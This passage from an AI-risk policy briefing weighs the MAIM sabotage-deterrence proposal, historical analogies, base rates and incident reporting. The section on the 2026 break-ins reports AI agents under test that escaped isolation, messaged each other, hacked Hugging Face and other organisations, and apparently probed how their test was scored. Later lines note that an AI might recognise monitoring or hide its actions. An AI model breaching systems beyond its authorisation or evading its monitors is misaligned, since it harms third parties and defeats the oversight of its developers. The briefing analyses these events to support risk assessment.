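*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious use of the nuclear analogy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none will race ahead alone. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

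Suppose China learns that an American company is about to hand its research over to thousands of AI systems. Chinese hackers secretly corrupt the company's work. If the company carries on, they attack its data centres openly, and if that fails too, China threatens the data centres with missiles. The US government, which expected this, agrees to slow down as long as China does the same.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims:

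- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
- It therefore attacks American AI projects.
- The United States backs down to avoid a world war.

Hendrycks and colleagues present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a forecast of what states will do. They also recommend it as the safest course available and propose ways to make it more stable, such as agreed escalation steps and inspections. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the policy dangerous.

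In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails four of them and may fail the rest. Most of the debate since has been about four conditions: clear thresholds, detection, attribution and the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

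**Clear thresholds.** A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research moves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would be large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a threshold, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They cite projections that reaching superintelligence would then take months or years, long enough for a rival to step in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, had already objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It also notes that some people expect the last stage to go too fast for a rival to notice.

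Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would recognise a national blackout, while a company that goes from automating a tenth of its research to nine-tenths passes no point that is as obvious.

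Radar and satellites can detect an incoming missile attack. Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that spies could track AI progress as reliably. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm might matter more. A breakthrough could come suddenly, the work is spread over many sites, and each side would hide what it was doing. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was rushing to build superintelligence, or it might fail to notice a real attempt.

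MIRI considers this argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, but a government needs something like those inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large AI projects are hard to hide and most laboratories have lax security, so rivals can already learn a lot about them. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. That is true, but a policy of sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to a breakthrough may sabotage the rival's project, when otherwise it may just have spent more on its own AI.

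**Attribution.** Nuclear powers can usually tell who has fired at them, but AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a government would punish if the attackers were AI agents with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who would carry it out. This explains how the threat of sabotage could deter a company, but it fits badly with their argument that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the victim cannot tell who attacked, or takes the damage for an accident, it won't get the warning, and it might blame the wrong country.

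**Survivable retaliation.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for how much this matters. Let V be what a country gains from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage the country suffers if it does not, and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking first pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

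As an invented example, let D be 1,000 and I be 10. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, it is worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 122. If the enemy hides missiles in submarines and the chance falls to 10%, the gain has to exceed 9,100, about 75 times as much. A country that can count on retaliating can therefore risk waiting in a crisis.

According to the same paper, a race to AGI offers no such reassurance, because the winner would dominate the loser completely, and the loser would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. The claim of complete domination assumes that AI would neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive even an ingenious attack. If they did, the loser could still retaliate, so it would have less reason to fear or sabotage a rival's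 AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM works by stopping a project in advance, so it needs no second strike. But it does need sabotage to succeed, or at least do damage. MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful, and that a rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that this protection could be dangerous, because a project secure against spies and hackers could be threatened only with missiles.

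The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague thresholds can deter. But if that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter China from attacking the data centres the grid supplies.

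### What is left of the comparison

Hendrycks and Khoja now say that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was meant for teaching, and that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that nuclear deterrence is much more stable than MAIM. So a briefer can present MAIM as an argument about what frightened governments would do, but should not suggest that it has the track record of nuclear deterrence.

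Hendrycks and Khoja offer a closer comparison, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because it involves sabotage before the weapon exists. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States was more cautious with China, a bigger rival. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack.

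Cold War history also supports the opposite policy. RAND's Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who wrote an early critique of MAIM with a colleague, have since offered alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

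The two sides disagree about whether data centres are more like Cold War cities or Cold War missiles, and nothing in Cold War history shows which is correct. Each superpower protected its missiles in silos and submarines, but in 1972 they agreed to leave nearly all their cities without missile defences. MAIM treats data centres like the cities, which had to stay exposed so that neither side felt safe enough to attack, while a strategy of resilience treats them more like the missiles, which had to survive an attack.

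In December 2025 Delaney put the chance that China would expect to lose its power at about 70%. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that it would attack, and if it attacked, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second estimate already counts only attacks that delay American AI by six months, so the chance of that delay is the product of the first two figures, 42%. The other 17 percentage points, which a defence minister would want to hear about first, are cases in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

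### The Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "An AGI race is a suicide race", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece that also opposes the race. An executive order of November 2025 compared a federal science programme to the Manhattan Project.

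The Manhattan Project analogy implies that a government can get a decisive technology first by concentrating money and talent on it. This worked for the bomb because physicists knew roughly what they had to build, the government controlled the work, and the war justified almost any expense. AI has plenty of money and talent, but companies control most of both. AGI also has no agreed definition, so officials would have no equivalent of the first bomb test to show that they had finished.

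Two facts also make the project an awkward precedent. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany, the rival that had prompted the race, was far from building a bomb, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. Hendrycks and colleagues instead object to an AI Manhattan Project on the grounds that rivals would respond. American scientists worked in secret on a weapon that few foreigners expected, but an AI project on that scale would need enormous data centres, and the commission proposed it publicly.

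Whether a race would make China give up or speed up depends on what kind of contest it is. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, contrasts two games from Cold War strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they both crash. Kluth thinks Chicken is the better and more frightening match. A player who is sure that the other will keep racing should race too in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but should swerve in Chicken. An American crash programme would therefore persuade China to stop only if Chinese leaders thought racing was worse than losing; otherwise, it would persuade them to go faster.

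### Pandemics

The comparison with pandemics usually supports the argument for preparing before an emergency is visible. That argument holds for disease because infections multiply, so a small response in the first week can do more than a large one in the third month. Harm could grow in a similar way from AI that copies itself between computers, or from a hacking tool that thousands of criminals download on the same day. In both cases, governments could agree in advance who has the power to disconnect a system and how they would warn each other.

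The pandemic analogy fails partly because companies make money from AI, and their customers would object if the government switched off a useful product. Health officials also know what a pandemic looks like and can practise for one, but governments would have to agree that an AI emergency had begun, perhaps while the company involved was denying it. Unlike a virus, an AI system might also study the defences against it.

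Neustadt and May examine a contrasting case. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine influenza. Officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme that December. The pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness.

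Preparing was still reasonable. Neustadt and May thought officials were wrong to treat making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of giving it out, but the officials never settled on an answer. AI planners could separate the decision to build the means to shut down a dangerous system from the decision to use them. Building them commits a government to much less, and officials can decide beforehand what evidence would justify each step.

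### The Year 2000 problem

Older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 machines would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several years checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong when the date came. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of this work at $300 billion to $600 billion. Russian officers even joined Americans in Colorado over the New Year to watch missile-warning data together, in case a computer fault looked like an attack.

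Sceptics about AI risk cite the Y2K bug as an expensive false alarm. Others reply that little went wrong because people fixed the problem beforehand. A quiet New Year would be expected under either account, so it doesn't show which is right. Countries such as Italy and Russia provide better evidence for the sceptics, because they prepared much less and also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that engineers elsewhere had already repaired.

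The Year 2000 problem doesn't transfer easily to AI, whether it is read as an exaggerated danger or as a disaster that repairs prevented. It had a known cause and a fixed date, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see whether a repair worked. Nobody can run a comparable test for loss of control of AI. A sceptic who cites the Year 2000 problem has shown that experts can overstate a danger, but not that they are overstating the danger from AI. Someone who cites the successful repairs has shown that dull work can prevent a disaster when people know what to fix. That supports funding to patch hospital networks against AI-assisted hackers much better than it supports confidence that researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time.

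### The analogies side by side

| Analogy | What it gets right | Where it breaks | Policy it tends to bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | The strongest systems depend on scarce hardware from few suppliers | Chips have ordinary uses, and anyone with the weights can copy a finished model | Treaties, inspectors and limits on chip exports |
| Encryption controls | Governments struggle to recall software once people have copied it | Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than encryption did | Fewer controls and more spending on defence |
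| Nuclear power regulation | Developers can have to show that a product is safe before they use it | Regulators know much less about how AI fails | Licences, audits and incident reports |
| Mutual assured destruction | Fear of a rival's breakthrough can restrain both sides | Thresholds are vague, progress is hard to see and sabotage may only cause delay | Threats of sabotage, with data centres left exposed |
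| Sabotage of Iran's programme | States do attack projects that they fear | China and the United States can answer with nuclear weapons | Cyber operations and plans for strikes |
| Manhattan Project | Concentrated money and talent can speed up a technology | Companies own most AI, nobody agrees on the finishing line and rivals can see the effort | A secret government crash programme |
| Pandemics | Harm can spread faster than governments respond | AI has owners and customers, and may adapt to countermeasures | Early warning, stockpiles and emergency powers |
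| Year 2000 as a false alarm | Experts can overstate a danger and governments can overspend on it | The quiet result came after years of repairs | Waiting for stronger evidence |
| Year 2000 as a disaster averted | Routine work can prevent failures that nobody then notices | AI has no fixed deadline and, for loss of control, no known repair | Money for checking and repairing systems |

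## Estimating likelihood from base rates

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened. It comes from counting many past cases, called the reference class, whereas an analogy compares AI with only one. Suppose 3 of a ministry's last 20 software projects finished on time. An official who knows nothing else about the next project should give it about a 15% chance of doing so. But if the contractor for the next project ran five of those 20, including all three that finished on time, the figure is 60%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because they use different reference classes.

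Security officials find base rates appealing because they can check the counting themselves. The method works well for hazards with a long record. AI has caused no catastrophe so far, and people disagree about what to count instead.

### Hazards with a record

Geologists can date old eruptions, and astronomers can count asteroids. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government therefore has frequencies for both, which convert easily to the 30-year period that Congress asked about:

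| Hazard | Average interval | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres across, able to devastate a city | 100 years | 26% |
| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across, able to devastate a country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres across, with global effects | 10 million years | 0.0003% |

These rates are averages, so a supereruption is never "due". They are useful because volcanoes aren't affected by politics and don't gain new abilities, so the causes of eruptions hardly change.

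Base rates are harder to establish for hazards that people cause. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. If the risk were the same every year, 80% over a century would mean about 1.6% a year. They give no figure for AI, only the description "deeply uncertain" and a note that the likelihood depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems.

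### What an empty record proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That makes 81 years without an attack, but it would be foolish to conclude that the chance is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases:

Chance of an event next year = (years with an event + 1) / (years observed + 2)

For nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%. The rule adds 1 to the number of attacks and 2 to the number of years because it assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every yearly rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without.

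Another approach is to ask how high the yearly chance could be before 81 clean years became surprising. If the chance is p, the probability of 81 clean years is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. The record sets no lower bound above zero, because a yearly chance of one in a million would also fit it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have used general-purpose AI widely for nearly four years without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives 1/6, or about 17%, for the coming year, and the upper bound is about 53%. A briefer who told a minister that "a standard statistical method" puts the risk at 17% would have the arithmetic right but would badly mislead the minister, because the figure reflects a lack of data rather than evidence of danger. With no data at all the rule gives 50%, and four years is too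 short a record to bring that down very far. The rule would give the same 17% chance of causing a global catastrophe next year to any product that has been on sale for four years without causing one, even a harmless one.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 5% and another at 0.05%. Four years without one would have an 81% chance of happening if the first analyst is right and a 99.8% chance if the second is. The record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the second estimate, although the two estimates differ a hundredfold. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly chance below 1%.

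The estimate also depends on the starting date. AI research has existed as a field since 1956, and 70 years without a catastrophe give a chance of 1.4%. Starting the count two years ago, on the grounds that only recent AI can act for long without help, gives 25%. The nuclear estimate also doubles, to 2.4%, if the count includes 1945 as a year with an attack.

Both methods also assume that the yearly chance stays constant. That is already doubtful for nuclear weapons, since the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet year, and Willis and colleagues note that leaders' decisions can change it rapidly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses a clock to express its judgement of global danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban crisis and now stands at 85 seconds,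 partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions. These settings reflect an opinion about how the rate has changed, which can't be checked against the record.

Estimating future risk from a past rate assumes that the underlying conditions stay the same, and for AI they have not. The chatbots of 2022 could not take over a company's network, but AISI's tests found that a 2026 model could take over a weakly defended one. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is therefore evidence about the systems of 2023, not today's. The rate could also fall if developers' safeguards improve faster than the systems' capabilities. For extinction, the lack of a past case is no evidence either way, because anyone alive to check the record would find that it hasn't happened.

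A short record matters less when scientists understand the mechanism. When Compton judged the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, he had no past atomic explosions to count, but physicists could calculate how the nuclei would react. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI system's design whether it will act against its operators.

### Choosing what to count

People who want a base rate for AI therefore borrow the record of something else. There are four common choices.

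**New technologies.** Suppose someone lists 50 major inventions, from the steam engine to the smartphone, and decides that none has caused a global catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/52 chance, or about 2%, that the next one will cause a catastrophe over its whole life, not per year. But the count is open to dispute. Ocean-going ships carried smallpox to the Americas, where it killed a large part of the population, and burning coal and oil is changing the climate. Counting both as catastrophes raises the estimate to nearly 6%. Nuclear weapons would still count as "no catastrophe", although they could yet cause one.

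One reference class is species and states that met a stronger rival. Most of the large mammals of Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. From these counts, Laplace's rule gives a 72% probability of war in the next case. Historians dispute some of his cases, and many of the losing states survived. More importantly, this class treats AI as a rival with its own aims, a point on which the two sides disagree.

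**Accidents in complex systems.** The world's nuclear power stations have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 10,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 25 years with more than 400 reactors running. It is unclear what would correspond to a reactor for AI. It could be a model, a data centre or each of a million running copies, and the choice changes the estimate enormously.

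Most of these accidents were also much smaller than a global catastrophe. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, lists 583 deaths from the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, 68 from a 1979 anthrax leak at a Soviet laboratory, and an estimated 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl. Ortega groups nuclear power, aviation, risky biological research and advanced AI together because the worst event in each could kill thousands of people quickly. None of the three accidents meets Chin's threshold for a catastrophe, which is several million deaths. This class is therefore a reason to expect AI accidents, but not global ones. A laboratory leak of a pathogen that spreads may be the exception, since one estimate Ortega cites is that it could kill tens of millions. Software can also copy itself, so such leaks may be the part of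 the class most worth studying.

**Failed predictions of doom.** The American preacher William Miller expected the world to end by 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. If 100 such predictions have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of coming true. But a list of past predictions can't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Warnings of smaller disasters have a better record. For example, engineers doubted the New Orleans levees before Hurricane Katrina.

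| Reference class | Count | Estimate | What the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | No catastrophes among 50 inventions (invented list) | 2% | A global catastrophe over one technology's life |
| Stronger rivals | 12 wars in 16 contests between powers | 72% | War in one contest |
| Complex systems | 2 severe accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | 0.015% | A severe accident at one reactor in one year |
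| Predictions of doom | None correct out of 100 (invented list) | 1% | One prediction coming true |

Averaging these figures would not be meaningful, because they refer to different events over different periods. They also show that base rates do little to settle how likely a catastrophe is, since people choose the reference class that matches what they already believe about AI, and the resulting percentage reflects that belief. A person who sees AI as a normal technology will count technologies, one who expects superintelligence will count displaced species, and a sceptic who distrusts the people giving the warnings will count failed prophets.

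Analysts can present their uncertainty more honestly by assigning a probability to each reference class. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that AI resembles earlier technologies, with a 2% chance of catastrophe over its life, and a 10% chance that it is more like a stronger rival, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. The combined estimate is 6.8%, and almost three quarters of it comes from the class the analyst thinks unlikely. Halving the 2% would lower the total only to 5.9%. An official who sees this calculation knows to ask about the 10% and what evidence would raise or lower it.

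### Learning from near misses

Engineers who study rare disasters count precursors, which are events that could have led to a disaster, and estimate how likely each was to do so. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nothing had leaked into the surroundings, but the US nuclear regulator estimated a chance of about 0.6% that the corrosion would have led to reactor core damage.

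Adding up such estimates gives a rate even when no disaster has happened:

Yearly rate = sum of each precursor's chance of becoming a catastrophe / years observed

In a hypothetical example, a regulator records nine AI incidents in two years. Each safeguard against catastrophe fails one time in ten. In eight of the incidents, two safeguards were still in place, so each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. In the ninth, only one was left, so the chance was 10%. These chances add up to 18% over the two years, or 9% a year, and the ninth incident accounts for more than half of the total.

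This estimate assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the second safeguard fails in half the cases where the first does, each of the eight incidents had a 5% chance instead of 1%, and the yearly rate rises to 25%. An AI system that can recognise one kind of monitoring may well recognise another, so the estimate that assumes independence is probably too low for loss of control.

People can also interpret the same near miss in opposite ways. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that automated warning systems failed several times during the Cold War and that people averted disaster by pausing to think. Worried listeners will notice the failures, while calmer ones will notice that someone always caught them. Both readings fit the record until somebody works out how close each false alarm came to causing a launch.

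### The 2026 break-ins as precursors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations since April during badly configured tests. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

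The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) compares these tests to a demonstration of a guided missile that veers off course after launch. The comparison is fair to the sceptics' case, because the developers were running hacking tests and the agents hacked the wrong target. It also fits a more worried reading, because a missile that veers off course is dangerous even if people meant to launch it.

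The Hugging Face attack should count as one incident rather than 700, because agents that run on the same model, work on the same test and exchange messages are not independent. Counted this way, the two companies had disclosed at least five unauthorised break-ins by early September.

The next step is to ask which safeguards held. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitoring also failed for a time. According to OpenAI's incident report and *Fortune*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th. Other protections remained: Hugging Face noticed the attack, the agents had a narrow aim, and OpenAI could still act to contain them once it knew.

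If each of the five incidents had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the total chance would be between about 0.05% and 5%. The number of incidents is reasonably firm, but the chance per incident is a guess that covers a hundredfold range, so the incidents do not yet give a probability of catastrophe. A briefer can say with confidence that precursors have started to occur and that a developer took days to recognise one of them, which is more than anyone could have said in 2024.

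### The Chinese ship

The Intercept focuses mainly on a different incident, in which it argues that military use of AI "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". Its account is based on a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The incident took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' retelling of the CNN story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which officers are used to trusting, and circulated it. The military prepared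 to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The US military moved to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two anonymous sources |
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Anonymous sources; CNN could not find out what the cargo was |
| The report "almost started a war" | One source's opinion |
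| China would have fought back | No public evidence |

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* separates what the four sources claimed from what the two claimed. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that nobody has made the ship's name or the exact date public. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, and what checks the report went through. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

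The core of the story is credible, since four people described it and the sequence of errors is specific. But the dozens of articles about it all rely on one piece of reporting, and some make it more dramatic. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says CNN reported that the error "almost started World War III", but CNN quoted a source who said "a war". The headline of Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) also moves the incident from spring to September. A careful briefer would say only that CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that the military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an AI error.

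Several more things had to go wrong before the incident could lead to nuclear war. Suppose, using invented figures, that the late review had a 30% chance of missing the error, a boarding had a 10% chance of leading to shots, shots had a 5% chance of leading to war, and a war had a 10% chance of becoming nuclear. The chance of war was then 0.15%, and of nuclear war 0.015%. If each step were twice as likely, the chance of nuclear war would be 16 times as high. An official who disagrees with any of these figures can replace it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a claim that the incident "almost" led to war.

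False reports about Chinese ships can occur without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none of the ingredients. The dispute was bitter but did not lead to fighting. Counting the 2026 incident as evidence of AI risk requires knowing whether AI makes such mistakes more frequent or harder to catch.

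AI has put pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, according to CNN's sources, cited in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. One source said the error described in that article was not the only one of its kind. If analysts produce more reports, the total number of mistakes could rise even if AI makes each report more accurate. For example, 1,000 reports with a 1% rate of serious error contain 10 mistakes, while 5,000 with a 0.5% rate contain 25, and the same reviewers have to find them.

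Nobody outside the government can calculate the real near-miss rate. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Counting one near miss against all those prompts may understate the risk, because the analyst may have used a different system and most prompts have nothing to do with intercepting ships. The useful denominator would be the number of AI-assisted intelligence reports that reached someone planning an operation.

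### What incident reports would have to record

Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes requiring American AI companies to report incidents to a government agency. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose a serious threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. If such an amateur uses the model to do so, that is an incident even if nobody is harmed. The company would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could investigate the cause and require every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

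The proposal counts near misses, as reporting rules for nuclear power and aviation do, which makes it much more useful than a list of disasters. But it would have missed much of what happened in 2026, because it covers models that companies have released to the public, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. Ortega notes that the same approach could extend to internal use, and after July the case for that is strong. The duty to report also falls on AI companies, so the agency might never learn of an error inside a military command. Ortega suggests that customers may need a way to report as well.

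A further difficulty is that the definition depends on what each company claims. A company that promises little has few claims for events to weaken, so it would report fewer incidents than a company that makes bold promises about the same model. That may be acceptable for an agency that wants early warning, but it rules out comparing the two companies' rates. To produce a rate, the agency would also need a fixed list of events that every company reports, and each report would have to include:

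- how much comparable use took place without an incident, such as hours in which agents had access to a network
- the model and version, so that analysts don't mix the record of weak systems with that of strong ones
- what people had told the system to do, since a break-in during a hacking test means something different from one during office work
- which safeguards failed, which held, and whether one cause could have defeated them all
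- when the incident happened, when someone found it, and who found it

Knowing who found each incident helps to estimate how many went unnoticed. Suppose the developers' monitoring caught 20 incidents and outsiders noticed 10, with 5 on both lists. Monitoring caught half of the incidents that outsiders noticed, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 40. Of these, 25 are known, so about 15 went unnoticed. The method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for everyone to see, as they would be if an AI system were hiding its actions.

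The causes of incidents need the same care. In a letter to President Trump, the Democratic representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited the Chinese ship and an American strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school as examples of AI misuse, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But elsewhere in the letter they wrote only "if" the military acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, so a register should record AI's role in the strike as unknown. The representatives asked for information about past chatbot incidents and a briefing by 11 November.

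Reported incidents will almost certainly rise in the first year of any new reporting scheme, because companies and commands will start reporting events that they used to keep to themselves. Officials should therefore wait for a second year under the same rules before treating a change in the count as evidence that the danger has changed.

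## Using expert forecasts, scenarios and exercises where no record exists

An incident register needs years of reports before officials can use it to estimate how often incidents happen. Until then, they can ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, write scenarios of how one might happen, or rehearse the response. All three provide weaker evidence than a record of incidents. A survey records what a group of people believe, a scenario describes one possible course of events, and an exercise shows how one group responded to a scenario someone else wrote.

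### A tournament that didn't settle the argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, of whom 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear policy and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and once more after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that made other people more accurate.

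The institute published the results in 2023. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The organisers had hoped that specialist knowledge and forecasting skill would produce a consensus, but the two groups barely moved towards each other, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The groups may have started from different assumptions, one from how rarely species like ours die out and the other from how capable AI could become. They had read each other's arguments for months, so a fact that one side missed probably doesn't explain the eightfold difference.

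Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to achieve:

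| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' view of how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to discount their view of extinction risk, because someone who predicts test scores correctly can still be wrong about whether a capable system would kill anyone.

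### What the newer surveys asked

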